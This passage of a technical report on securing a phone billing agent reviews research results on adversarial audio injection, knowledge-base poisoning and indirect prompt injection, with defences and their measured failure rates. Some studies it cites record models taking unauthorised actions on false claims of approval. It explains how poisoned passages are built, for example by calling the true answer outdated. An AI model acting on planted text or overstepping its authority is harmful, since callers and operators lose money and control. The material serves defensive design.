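Opus is a compression format common in internet calls, and AAC is common in streaming. The researchers applied both to audio files on a computer and placed no calls. They name G.711, the long-established telephone format, as a possible channel but report no results for it. G.711 also runs at 64 kbps, but it compresses sound differently, so the results in the Opus column may not hold on an ordinary phone line. The supplier can't count on the telephone's narrow frequency range for protection either, because in the researchers' analysis 88% of the alteration's energy was below 4 kHz, and telephone speech occupies most of that range.

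Attack audio made for one model didn't work on the other two, so the attacker has to know which model the agent uses and obtain a copy. The alteration is also audible. At the strength used for the table, the speech remained intelligible but averaged only 1.7 on a standard quality scale that runs to about 4.6. A weaker alteration sounded better but lowered the success rate without compression to 58%, 30% and 6% on the three models.

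Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, focused on making the alteration hard to notice. Their attacker tampers with a recording that someone else gives to the model, without knowing what that person will ask. A caller who plays a voicemail to the billing agent would give an attacker a similar opportunity. With full access to 13 open models, the researchers achieved average success rates of 79 to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour.

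The researchers then sent altered files to three commercial agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI through the companies' programming interfaces. The files triggered unauthorised tool use in 41 to 65% of attempts. These rates are probably higher than a new attacker would get, because the researchers used only audio that had already worked on a local model. All of these tests used digital audio files, with no telephone line.

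Neither study shows an attack that is both hard to notice and able to survive a phone call. Roh and colleagues argue that these aims conflict, because an alteration that survives compression must use frequencies that people hear well. Chen and colleagues' audio might still survive some processing, since resampling and filtering did little to help a detector tell it from clean audio. For now, the supplier should treat altered audio as a plausible threat with an unknown success rate on its phone line.

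A cascade has an advantage here because altered audio can mislead its language model only by making the recogniser write the attacker's words, which text checks can then examine. If the supplier uses a speech-to-speech model, it can get part of this advantage by running a separate recogniser beside the model. If the model requests a payment plan but the separate transcript doesn't mention one, the software can refuse the request. The recogniser should not share its audio-processing component with the main model. One of the Mistral agents shared that component with the model used to make the audio, and the tool attack worked on it in 41% of attempts even though the rest of its language model was different.

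In Chen and colleagues' tests, warnings in the model's instructions lowered the attack success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to review its own answer caught only 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of clean audio. A detector that examined the model's internal attention patterns caught 93% of attacks, but only 69% once the attacker adapted to it. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't see those patterns.

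### Confirmation by voice or keypad

Confirmation helps against all four problems because it adds a step between what the system hears and what it does. One of Chen and colleagues' tests suggests how much this can matter. The attack tried to make three models read a calendar and email its contents to an outsider. It succeeded in 95% and 83% of attempts on two of them but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending. Nothing required Voxtral-Mini to ask, so the attack could still succeed. Software that blocks the tool until a confirmation is recorded would give stronger protection.

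The read-back should be a fixed sentence filled in with the exact values from the pending tool request. If the model composes the sentence itself, it may say £40 while requesting £400. A "yes" should approve only that request, and the agent should ask again if the amount or date changes.

Reading back everything the caller says would make calls too long. If the question takes 4 seconds, the answer takes 1 and the caller waits 1.85 seconds, as estimated earlier, each read-back adds about 7 seconds. Confirming all eight of a caller's utterances would add nearly a minute. But if 1,000 calls a month set up a payment plan and each needs one read-back, that adds only about two hours of call time a month. The supplier should therefore save read-backs for account changes and for words that select between opposite policies, such as "credit" and "debit".

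When the agent reads details back, callers sometimes say yes without listening, and the recogniser can mishear the reply. A dishonest caller will confirm anything that suits him, so a read-back protects against mistakes much better than against fraud.

Keypad entry bypasses the recogniser. The caller types an account number or presses 1 to accept a plan, and the telephone platform passes the digits to the software, so a voice in the background can't change them. The platform should accept key tones only while waiting for an entry, because a recording can contain tones too. A key press also doesn't show who pressed the key. Keypads are slow for long numbers, useless for most words and difficult for someone who is driving or has limited use of their hands, so the supplier needs an alternative such as a transfer to staff.

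### Confidence scores and second transcripts

Many recognisers can give each word a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the word is to be correct. The supplier should store these scores with the transcript and require the agent to read an important word back to the caller when its score is low. Storing the scores is inexpensive, but choosing the threshold for a read-back takes work. A high threshold interrupts callers who were understood correctly, while a low one lets errors through. The supplier needs to set it using recordings from its own line.

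The extra questions may also fall unevenly on callers. Bao cites a study in which five commercial recognisers had nearly twice the word error rate for African American speakers as for white speakers. If confidence scores follow the same pattern, some customers will face many more read-backs than others. A high score doesn't guarantee accuracy. "Debit" is a common word on a billing line, so the recogniser may be confident it heard it even when the caller said something else. Words that reverse a policy therefore need a read-back whatever their score.

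A second transcript can expose some of these errors. *RECOVER* (2026) describes a system that compares several transcripts of the same speech and corrects names using a list of known phrases. The transcripts can come from five runs of one recogniser or from five different recognisers, but they help only where their mistakes differ. If every recogniser wrongly writes "debit", comparing the transcripts won't expose the error.

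Disagreement between transcripts doesn't show which one is right. *MedAstra* (2026), which concerns spoken medical questions, gives the hypothetical example of a recogniser that writes "hypertension" when the speaker said "hypotension". Retrieving passages on both conditions wouldn't prove which word the speaker used. Bao tested a related approach that produced up to five transcripts of each question and combined the passages found for all of them. Bao also separately tried replacing names with similar-sounding ones from the document collection. Most of the loss in answer quality remained with either method.

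A second recogniser adds processing costs and may delay the reply if it finishes after the first. Only about 1,000 of the 80,000 utterances a month set up a payment plan, so running it on all of them would be wasteful. The supplier can run both recognisers at the same time on those 1,000 and have the agent ask the caller whenever the two disagree on an amount, a date or a word that changes which policy applies.

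## Controlling what gets into the knowledge base

A correctly transcribed question still gets a wrong answer if the search returns a false passage. Poisoning means planting false or malicious content in a knowledge base or cache so that the agent serves it later. On the billing line, an attacker could most obviously do this through imported web pages and help articles, and even a wrong deadline for late fees does harm.

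### What a poisoned passage has to do

A poisoned passage works only if the search returns it for the attacker's target question and it changes the model's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval and generation conditions, and later attacks build on their design.

The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the caller's question would rank high in the similarity search but give the model no information, while a convincing false statement might mislead the model but rank below the genuine passages. PoisonedRAG therefore puts the expected question in front of a false statement. A language model writes the statement, which is about 30 words long, and the attacker checks that a model reading only this statement gives the wrong answer. Adding the question moves the passage's embedding closer to the question's. An attacker with a copy of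 the embedding model can tune the added text further, but using the question unchanged worked about as well.

Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three public collections, whose knowledge bases held 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. They planted five false passages per question. The system retrieved the top five passages for each question, as the billing line does. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, it gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. A large knowledge base offers little protection because a planted passage competes only with the passages closest to the same question.

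The researchers also tested each half of the design separately. On the Natural Questions collection, planted passages that only repeated the question filled all of the top five search results but succeeded 3% of the time. False statements without the question filled about half of those places and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, another collection, the false statements alone succeeded every time, so an attacker may not need to know the question's exact wording.

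Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Callers already phrase the same question in many ways, which gives the billing line a little of this protection. Removing duplicate passages made no difference, because the model that wrote the planted passages had worded each one differently. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted, since genuine passages then reached the answering model too.

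### One planted passage, and newer models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that one poisoned passage can be enough, although the previous result suggested that poisoned passages must outnumber correct ones. In their attack, CorruptRAG, the passage mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated and presents the attacker's answer as the latest information. It succeeded in 84 to 98% of cases on four OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, compared with 52 to 83% for a single PoisonedRAG passage.

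A passage like this would look routine on a billing line, because genuine tariff notices also say that an old rate no longer applies. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model as a detector, it caught 95% of planted passages that contained explicit instructions but only 10% of the CorruptRAG passages, and it wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones. Adding more passages with the correct answer reduced the success rate of one version of the attack only from 97% to 80%.

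*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also plants one passage per question, but each passage tells a longer story. It describes invented events that explain why the old answer changed, then names institutions that supposedly accept the new one. The attack succeeded in 61 to 91% of cases on four small models. It would probably succeed less often in a full knowledge base. For Natural Questions, the search covered only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones. The results also varied between runs, with one configuration scoring 88% in the main comparison and 71% in a later test with the same listed settings.

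Newer commercial models remain vulnerable too. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 with an attack designed to get past filters. Earlier attacks often copy the expected question into the passage, so a simple filter that removed passages closely matching the question's wording cut PoisonedRAG's success on GPT-5.4-mini to 9%. The CamoDocs attack instead mixes false text with ordinary text on the same subject. It also replaces some words so that the planted passages' embeddings don't form a tight group.

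With ten planted passages per HotpotQA question, CamoDocs succeeded in 62% of cases on GPT-5.4-mini and 55% on Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over seven defences. CamoDocs works best on HotpotQA questions. On three open models, its average success rate was just over 60% for HotpotQA, but 32 to 35% for Natural Questions and about 25% for MS-MARCO.

| Attack | Planted passages per question | Models | Success rate | Defences in place |
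|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, simple version | 5 | Eight, including PaLM 2 and GPT-4 | 88–99% | None |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | Four from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations | 84–98% | None |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | Four with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 61–91% | None |
| CamoDocs | 10 | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62% and 55% | Seven, tested one at a time |

The falling percentages don't show that models are becoming safer, because the attacks, test conditions and defences all differ. The test questions were also about public facts that a model may have learned in training, which could help it resist a false passage. A model won't have learned the supplier's current late fee in training, so it may be more likely to accept a false one.

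All four studies assume that the attacker can add text to the knowledge base. An agent that learns from its own calls can give any caller that ability.

### Knowledge taken from past calls

Companies have thousands of recorded calls in which staff answer customers' questions, and turning them into a knowledge base is cheaper than writing one. *From Transcripts to AI Agents* (Pachtrachai, Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that does this for estate agents and specialist recruiters.

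A language model first grades each transcript on two scores. For the observation score, it checks whether each thing the staff member said fits what the caller said and what came earlier in the call:

observation score = staff utterances that fit the conversation ÷ all staff utterances graded

The other score counts utterances that are polite, professional and clear enough to understand on their own. Its definition explicitly excludes whether they are true. The pipeline keeps only transcripts that score above 0.8, labels their topics, and repeatedly picks the call that adds the most new topics. A language model then extracts facts and procedures from the chosen calls, and these become the agent's only source of knowledge.

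Suppose a caller tells a member of the supplier's staff, "Someone said I won't get a late fee if I pay within 45 days." The real limit is 14 days, but the staff member politely confirms 45 without checking. The reply fits what the caller said, so it passes on both scores. The extraction model then records that customers have 45 days to pay without a late fee, and the billing agent repeats this to other customers.

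The grading could even penalize staff for correcting callers. If the staff member had read the 14-day limit from a screen, the grader might mark the correction as unsupported because the transcript wouldn't show the screen. In a call with ten staff utterances, three corrections marked this way would lower the observation score to 0.7, and the pipeline would discard the call.

Selecting calls because they cover new topics adds to the risk. A false rule that nobody else mentions may count as a new topic, which makes that call more likely to be selected. There may then be no other call on the subject to contradict it.

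Pachtrachai and colleagues didn't test whether a false statement could pass through the pipeline into the agent's answers. Their attack tests covered only live calls, in which simulated callers tried to override the agent's instructions or draw it outside its role. The agent handled at least 98.5% of these correctly. Its factual accuracy was 97% for estate agents and 94% for recruiters, but the researchers measured this against the extracted knowledge, so an agent that repeated the false 45-day rule would have counted as accurate.

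One of the attack tests shows how such an error could persist. When simulated callers disputed the information the agent had retrieved, the agent kept to it every time. That is the right response to a dishonest caller, but if the stored rule is false, the agent will also reject a correction from a customer who has the right figure on her bill.

Some of the same researchers had earlier developed a way to copy a sales agent from recordings. In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1,000 calls and ranked them by the salesperson's performance. They studied about 40 strong calls to define the agent's role and style, and about 40 calls on each sub-topic to collect product details and answers to objections. They put all of this into the instructions the model receives at the start of every call.

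A false product claim in those instructions would be present in every conversation, whether or not a search returned it. The ranking might not remove it, since a persuasive salesperson can be wrong about the product. The team also fine-tuned the model on 50 questions and answers about the product and a dozen well-handled objections. If a false claim entered that training material, deleting the text later wouldn't remove its effect from the model. Seven evaluators scored the agent on 22 sales criteria, but the team reports no poisoning test.

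The supplier can use past calls to learn what customers ask, but its answers should come from its own tariff and payment rules. If staff want to use an answer from a call, they should treat it as outside text and check it against those rules first. Taking only the staff member's words is not enough, because the staff member may have repeated the caller's mistake. Pachtrachai and colleagues also report that automatic speaker labelling sometimes attributes words to the wrong person.

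### Controls on the way in

The attack studies offer little evidence on which entry controls work best. Lu and colleagues, for instance, leave tests of provenance checks to future work. The steps below are therefore ordered so that each comes after the ones it depends on. For example, an access filter can't work until someone has recorded who may see each passage.

The supplier should start by restricting who can write to the knowledge base. Each editor needs a personal account, which the supplier closes when that person leaves. The import program needs an account that can add text only to a holding area. The billing agent should have no write access. Its call notes belong in customer records, where the search for general answers can't reach them.

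The software should then record, for every passage, where the text came from, who added it, which version of the document it belongs to, when it takes effect and expires, and which customers may hear it. These details must be stored in separate fields that only authorised staff and programs can change, because an attacker can write any date or institution into the passage itself, which is what ToxicRAG relies on.

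The program should hold outside text, both first imports and updates, in quarantine, a separate store that the live agent doesn't search. When it fetches a known web page again and finds a change, it should quarantine the new version and leave the approved one in use. That closes the gap in the billing line's review of imported pages. Quarantine can delay updates to callers, so the supplier shouldn't depend on somebody else's website for urgent changes such as new prices.

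While the text is in quarantine, a program should strip anything a reader of the original page wouldn't see, including white-on-white text, letters too small to read, comments in the page's code and invisible characters. It also helps to compare the extracted text with the text visible on the displayed page. If the extracted text is much longer, someone should look at the difference before the page goes any further.

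A reviewer can now approve or reject the change. The reviewer should see the extracted text that the model will receive, with additions and deletions marked. At two minutes a passage, one person could read all 2,000 passages in about 67 hours. That is practical to do once, and nobody needs to repeat it if the software shows only the changes.

Careful reading will catch only some attacks. A sample CamoDocs passage about a musician contains stray references to Skype, Snapchat and PowerShell, even after a filter meant to improve its readability, but a CorruptRAG or ToxicRAG passage could look normal. The reviewer should therefore check amounts, deadlines, telephone numbers and bank details against a record kept by the team responsible for the policy. A second person should approve changes to bank details.

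During a call, the software should filter passages by customer and access rights before it runs the similarity search. Suppose the supplier has separate rules for business and household customers. If the software searches everything and filters afterwards, three of the top five passages might be business rules, leaving only two for answering a household caller. An attacker who could write to the business section could use this to push genuine household passages out of the top five, even though no household caller would hear the planted text. If the software filters first, all five passages can come from those the caller is allowed to hear. The access rights have to come from the identity check, because a model that sets its own filter could accept a caller's claim to be a business customer.

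Passages need an expiry date. Without one, last year's late fee stays in the search results beside this year's, and the model may use the wrong one. An attack that calls the true answer outdated is also more believable when the knowledge base contains many outdated answers. The software should warn the responsible team before a passage expires, because removing the only correct passage on a subject would leave any planted passage as the only one on that subject.

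The supplier also needs a way to remove a passage and everything derived from it. A false page on late fees may have produced several passages and their embeddings, a summary in a help article, and cached answers. An engineer can use the source field to find all of these if every program that copies or summarises a passage also copies the field. After removing them, the engineer should ask the original question again to check that the wrong answer has gone. If nobody knows which passage caused it, a traceback method may help. Lu and colleagues name two, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, but didn't test them.

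### Answering from passages separately

Some false passages will get through, so the search should make it hard for any one of them to determine an answer. When the model reads all five passages together, a planted passage that says the others are outdated can affect its answer. RobustRAG, a defence that Jung and colleagues tested, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. The model can still get a wrong answer from the planted passage, but that passage can't change how it reads the other four.

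RobustRAG depends on malicious passages making up less than half of those retrieved. The CamoDocs and PoisonedRAG attacks both broke that condition by planting ten passages per question. Against RobustRAG, PoisonedRAG still succeeded in 52% of cases on GPT-5.4-mini and 47% on Claude Haiku 4.5, while CamoDocs succeeded in 61% and 56%.

CorruptRAG still succeeded in 32% of cases on GPT-5.4-mini and 62% on Claude Haiku 4.5, even though one planted passage should be well within the limit. A likely reason is that HotpotQA questions usually need facts from more than one document. A genuine passage read alone often can't answer them, while the planted passage contains a complete answer. Divide-and-Vote, another defence that combines separate answers, held the same attack to 15% and 26% respectively.

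TrustRAG removes passages whose embeddings form a suspiciously tight group and passages that conflict with what the model learned in training. It was the strongest defence against CamoDocs, cutting the attack's success rate to 24% on GPT-5.4-mini and 8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it can also discard most of the genuine evidence. Jung and colleagues tried it on NeoQA, a test built on fictional events so that a model can't answer from memory. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and the share of correct answers fell from 29% to 6%. On HotpotQA, where the model could often answer from memory, accuracy fell only from 49% to 44%.

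Questions about the supplier's tariffs are more like those in NeoQA than those in HotpotQA, because the model has no reliable knowledge of the tariffs. A defence that compares passages with the model's memory is therefore a poor choice for the billing line, even if it works well on questions about public facts.

Answering from each passage separately also adds delay. The model has to run five times, and the software can't combine the answers until the slowest run finishes. Even if all five run at once, the agent can't start speaking as soon as the first sentence is ready, as it does now. The billing line has only 150 ms to spare, so the supplier should use this method during calls only for questions about payments. It can also run the method overnight on, say, the 200 most common questions, which takes 1,000 model runs and doesn't delay callers. Staff can then look into any question for which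 the passages give different answers.

### Five planted passages in the top five

Suppose a caller asks how long she has before a late fee applies. The correct answer is 14 days, but an attacker has changed an imported page so that it yields five passages with the limit given as 45 days. These passages have similarity scores from 0.91 to 0.95, while the best genuine passage scores 0.88, so a plain top-5 search returns only the planted ones. Generating a separate answer from each passage doesn't help, because all five answers are wrong.

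If the search returns only one passage from each source, four of the planted passages drop out. They are replaced by passages from the tariff sheet, the payment rules, a help article and a guide to reading bills. If all four replacements give the 14-day limit, the vote is four to one and the caller hears the right answer.

The vote fails if only one of those sources states the limit. The tariff sheet then gives 14 days, the imported page gives 45, and the other three passages give no answer. If the attacker controls a second source, the false answer wins two votes to one.

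| Situation | Votes for 14 days | Votes for 45 days | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit per source | 0 | 5 | 0 | Wrong |
| One passage per source, four genuine sources state the limit | 4 | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| One passage per source, one genuine source states the limit | 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie |
| As above, but the attacker controls two sources | 1 | 2 | 2 | Wrong |

Many questions probably have just one genuine source. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 ordinary questions from Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three truly relevant passages in the top five. A well-kept company knowledge base may have even fewer, because good editors state each rule in one place so they have only one passage to update.

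The limit also depends on what counts as a source. If the software counts web addresses, an attacker can put the same claim on three sites and take three places. It should instead count the organisation responsible for the text and treat copies as part of the original source. A help article that took its 45-day figure from the imported page appears to confirm the figure but adds no independent evidence.

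For questions about deadlines, amounts and payment details, the software should search only the supplier's own approved documents, so that no number of outside pages can override a correct tariff sheet. Voting among sources is more useful for general questions, such as how to use less electricity in winter, where several independent sources are likely to give the answer. If the vote is tied, the agent should say that it can't confirm the answer and offer to transfer the call.

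## Keeping retrieved text from steering the reply

Import controls reduce the number of bad passages, but the model still reads whatever the search and the tools return. A passage or an account comment might contain an instruction for the billing agent to ignore its payment rules, and the model has no firm boundary to stop it from obeying. The supplier's software can leave out text the model doesn't need and mark the rest as data. The supplier can also choose a model trained to rank instructions by source, screen incoming text with a classifier, and check each reply before the agent speaks it.

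### Sending only the fields an answer needs

To explain a high bill, the model needs the amount and perhaps the due date from the bill lookup, but not the comments on the account. If the software leaves the comments out of the model's input, a planted comment about new bank details can't influence the answer. This protection doesn't rely on any model's judgement, and it adds no noticeable delay.

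The software should also check the fields it keeps. It can accept a due date only if it is a valid date, and an amount only if it is a number. It can replace a free-text payment status with one of a few fixed codes, and limit the length of a customer's name and the characters it can contain. These checks won't catch a wrong amount in the right format.

Some answers depend on free text. Suppose a note reads, "Supervisor agreed to waive the March late fee." If the software deletes every note, the agent will demand a fee that a supervisor has already waived. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give a similar example of an email saying a department head has approved a travel refund. They argue that a defence that cuts an agent off from outside content will also make it ignore genuine approvals.

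The supplier can avoid this loss by giving staff a separate waiver field that only their own software can fill in. Knowledge-base passages are harder to reduce because they are free text and the model needs most of it.

### Marking retrieved text as data

Spotlighting means changing untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three forms:

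- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text, and the instructions tell the model never to obey anything between the markers.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, so that the marking runs through the whole passage.
- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read without help.

The researchers tested these defences on 1,000 artificial documents, each with a planted instruction to forget the task and answer with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack succeeded roughly 50 to 60% of the time. A warning in the model's instructions barely changed that rate. Delimiters cut it by about half, datamarking cut it to about 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. The billing agent's work is closer to answering questions about a document, and in that task the attack still succeeded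 against datamarking 8% of the time with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% with GPT-4.

Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns which ones the system uses can insert them too. For datamarking, they suggest a character from a Unicode range reserved for private use. Ordinary text shouldn't contain it, and the software can delete any copies before adding its own. Datamarking is a better choice than encoding for a phone agent, because encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at its tasks and base64 makes text about a third longer. The software should also remove the marking character from the model's output, in case the synthesiser pronounces it.

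A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. According to *RAISED* (2026), it needs no extra training or second model, but it lengthens the input with every tool response.

These methods are much weaker against adaptive attackers, who change their attack to suit the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents with tools. A fixed collection of attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of cases. When a search program used a language model to rewrite the attack text repeatedly, the success rate rose above 95% against both defences. Participants in a contest of more than 500 people found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

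One successful planted text presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help here, because the attacker's task appears to serve that request. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that in Google's tests, spotlighting worked mainly by breaking up the words that trigger an attack, so the model read them as unfamiliar fragments. A planted text that looks like a routine policy note may contain no such words, so spotlighting may not stop it.

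Spotlighting also doesn't protect against false facts. It is meant to stop the model from following instructions in a retrieved passage, but the model still relies on the passage for facts. If a planted passage gives the late-fee limit as 45 days, the agent will repeat that figure with or without datamarking.

### Models trained to rank instructions

Model developers also train their models to give some sources more authority than others. On the billing line, the supplier's instructions should rank above the caller's requests, and those requests above retrieved passages and tool results. The caller may choose the subject and ask for a payment plan within the supplier's rules. The model may use facts from a passage but should not act on any request in it.

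During training, the developer gives the model inputs in which sources conflict and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one. Wallace and colleagues proposed this in 2024, and *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset for training frontier models in the same way. Some methods also change how the model receives its input. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reviews one that adds a learned signal to every token to show its rank. An attacker can't fake this signal by typing text, as they could with a delimiter.

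The ranking is still a learned tendency, and the right text can override it. The same review cites a benchmark on which open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. It also cites research in which a claim of expertise was enough to override the ranking. A caller could make a similar claim by saying she is one of the supplier's engineers.

Nasr and colleagues also found that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, but 96% of the time once the search program adapted them. Adapted attacks succeeded in every case against StruQ, another training-based defense, mostly by imitating the system's own instructions.

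Training of this kind can also make a model worse at related tasks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a SecAlign model with the Llama model it came from. The user asked only for a summary of some emails, but the emails said the assistant already had permission to reply. Llama sent a reply in 54% of cases and SecAlign in 88%. The instructions in this test let the model act whenever it judged this appropriate, which may not suit SecAlign's training. In a separate test, both models were told to warn the user about suspicious content. Llama flagged 90% of planted instructions and SecAlign 55%. More training data may not solve the problem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

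Stating a limit explicitly takes very little effort and can help a good deal. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's email contained an authorised request and an unauthorised one, with no attacker involved. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the instructions added that messages to outsiders needed the user's approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. The billing agent's instructions should therefore state that notes and passages can't approve anything or change payment details, although this will help much less against a determined attacker.

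### Injection rates for current models

Several developers now publish injection rates for their models, and the security company Gray Swan runs independent tests. The table covers indirect injection only.

| Model | Attack success rate | How the test counts attempts | Who published the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | One attempt | Anthropic, on a Gray Swan benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Any success within 15 | Anthropic, same benchmark |
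| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Any success within 15 | Anthropic, same benchmark |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Any success within 15 | Anthropic, same benchmark |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Any success within 15 | Anthropic, same benchmark |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | Average over all attempts | OpenAI, on its own tests |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Any success within 15 | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Any success within 15 | Gray Swan |

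Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's published figures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures from an August 2026 update to its system card. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the Gray Swan results, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a second-hand figure for that newer model, which would put the success rate of indirect attacks at about 2.9%.

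GPT-5.6 Sol's two attack success rates, 20.0% and 3.77%, differ partly because the tests count attempts differently. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since some tasks are much easier to attack than others, but a rate per attempt always looks more reassuring than a rate over many attempts. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. The GPT-5.6 variants Terra and Luna resisted indirect attacks slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's tests, but did worse than Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark.

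The success rate of prompt injection also depends on where the agent works. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that all 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. No injection succeeded against the newer Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

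Recording zero successful attacks in one of these tests means only that the attacks tried there failed. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) describes a test of Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that product, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

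The published figures are useful for choosing a model, though none covers a telephone agent. Designers tend to choose small models to keep delays short, often open ones that they run on their own servers, and Gray Swan found open models generally more vulnerable. A fast model that follows instructions in retrieved text would be a poor choice for a line that can set up payment plans. Suppose a planted instruction reaches 300 calls a month, as a poisoned page on late fees could. At a success rate of 0.2% per reading, it would succeed less than once a month on average, compared with about 11 times at 3.77%.

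### Screening passages and transcripts

An injection classifier is a small model that scores how much a piece of text resembles an attack. Its developer trains it on harmless text and known attacks, and the company using it chooses the score that triggers an alarm. The supplier can screen knowledge-base passages when they enter quarantine, which adds nothing to a caller's wait, but transcripts and free-text tool results have to go through the classifier during the call.

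Classifiers do well on familiar attacks. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines the classifier PromptGuard 2 with a second model that audits the agent's behaviour, and VentureBeat reports that together they cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. But adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues got past three classifiers, including PromptGuard, more than 90% of the time, and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), cites earlier research in which adaptive attacks had a 50% success rate against eight defences.

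Nasr and colleagues' search program received the classifier's score after each attempt, which showed when a new wording came closer to passing. A caller, who hears only the agent's reply, wouldn't have that information. The researchers still consider classifiers worth using because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

Attacks with no suspicious wording are the hardest to catch. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of business emails that differed only in one clause, which either falsely claimed that the assistant already had approval to act or was neutral. PromptGuard scored a randomly chosen email with the false claim above a randomly chosen neutral one 43% of the time, and PromptGuard 2 did so 59% of the time, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is a hard test, since the email alone doesn't show what the user has approved. But a classifier on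 the billing line has the same problem when it checks a note saying that a supervisor waived a fee.

False alarms are the main drawback of running the classifier. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 80,000 monthly caller turns is an attack, and the classifier catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns. It would correctly flag 72 turns a month and wrongly interrupt 799, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

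*Configure input guardrails for an OpenShift AI voice agent* (2026), by Mike Hepburn of Red Hat, describes false alarms from the guardrails on a demonstration agent that took spoken pizza orders. An early version of the agent agreed to sell a pizza for one dollar when Hepburn told it to ignore its instructions. The first injection classifier he tried missed that request but gave an ordinary order for a pepperoni pizza a score of 0.77. A newer classifier blocked the attack and passed the order, though he tried only six sentences. The agent's own security instructions also set off the injection classifier, and a detector for meaningless text flagged the menu.

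Hepburn solved this by screening only the caller's latest message. This removes the alarms caused by the system's own text, but it can miss an instruction that a caller spreads over two turns. The billing line could screen the caller's last few turns together, still without including the supplier's instructions.

The response to an alarm should depend on which text caused it. If the classifier flags a retrieved passage, the software can drop it and use the next one in the search ranking, and the caller won't notice. If it flags the caller's words, the agent can ask her to rephrase the question. The software can also block account changes for the rest of the call, which does little harm to an honest customer who only wants her balance.

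### Claims that the agent cannot check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build a more general argument from the false approval in those emails. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the same flow of information can be proper in one setting and improper in another. To judge a request, an agent has to know who sent it, who will receive the result, whose interests are involved, what the request would do and who authorised it. An attacker can lie about any of these to make an improper request look proper.

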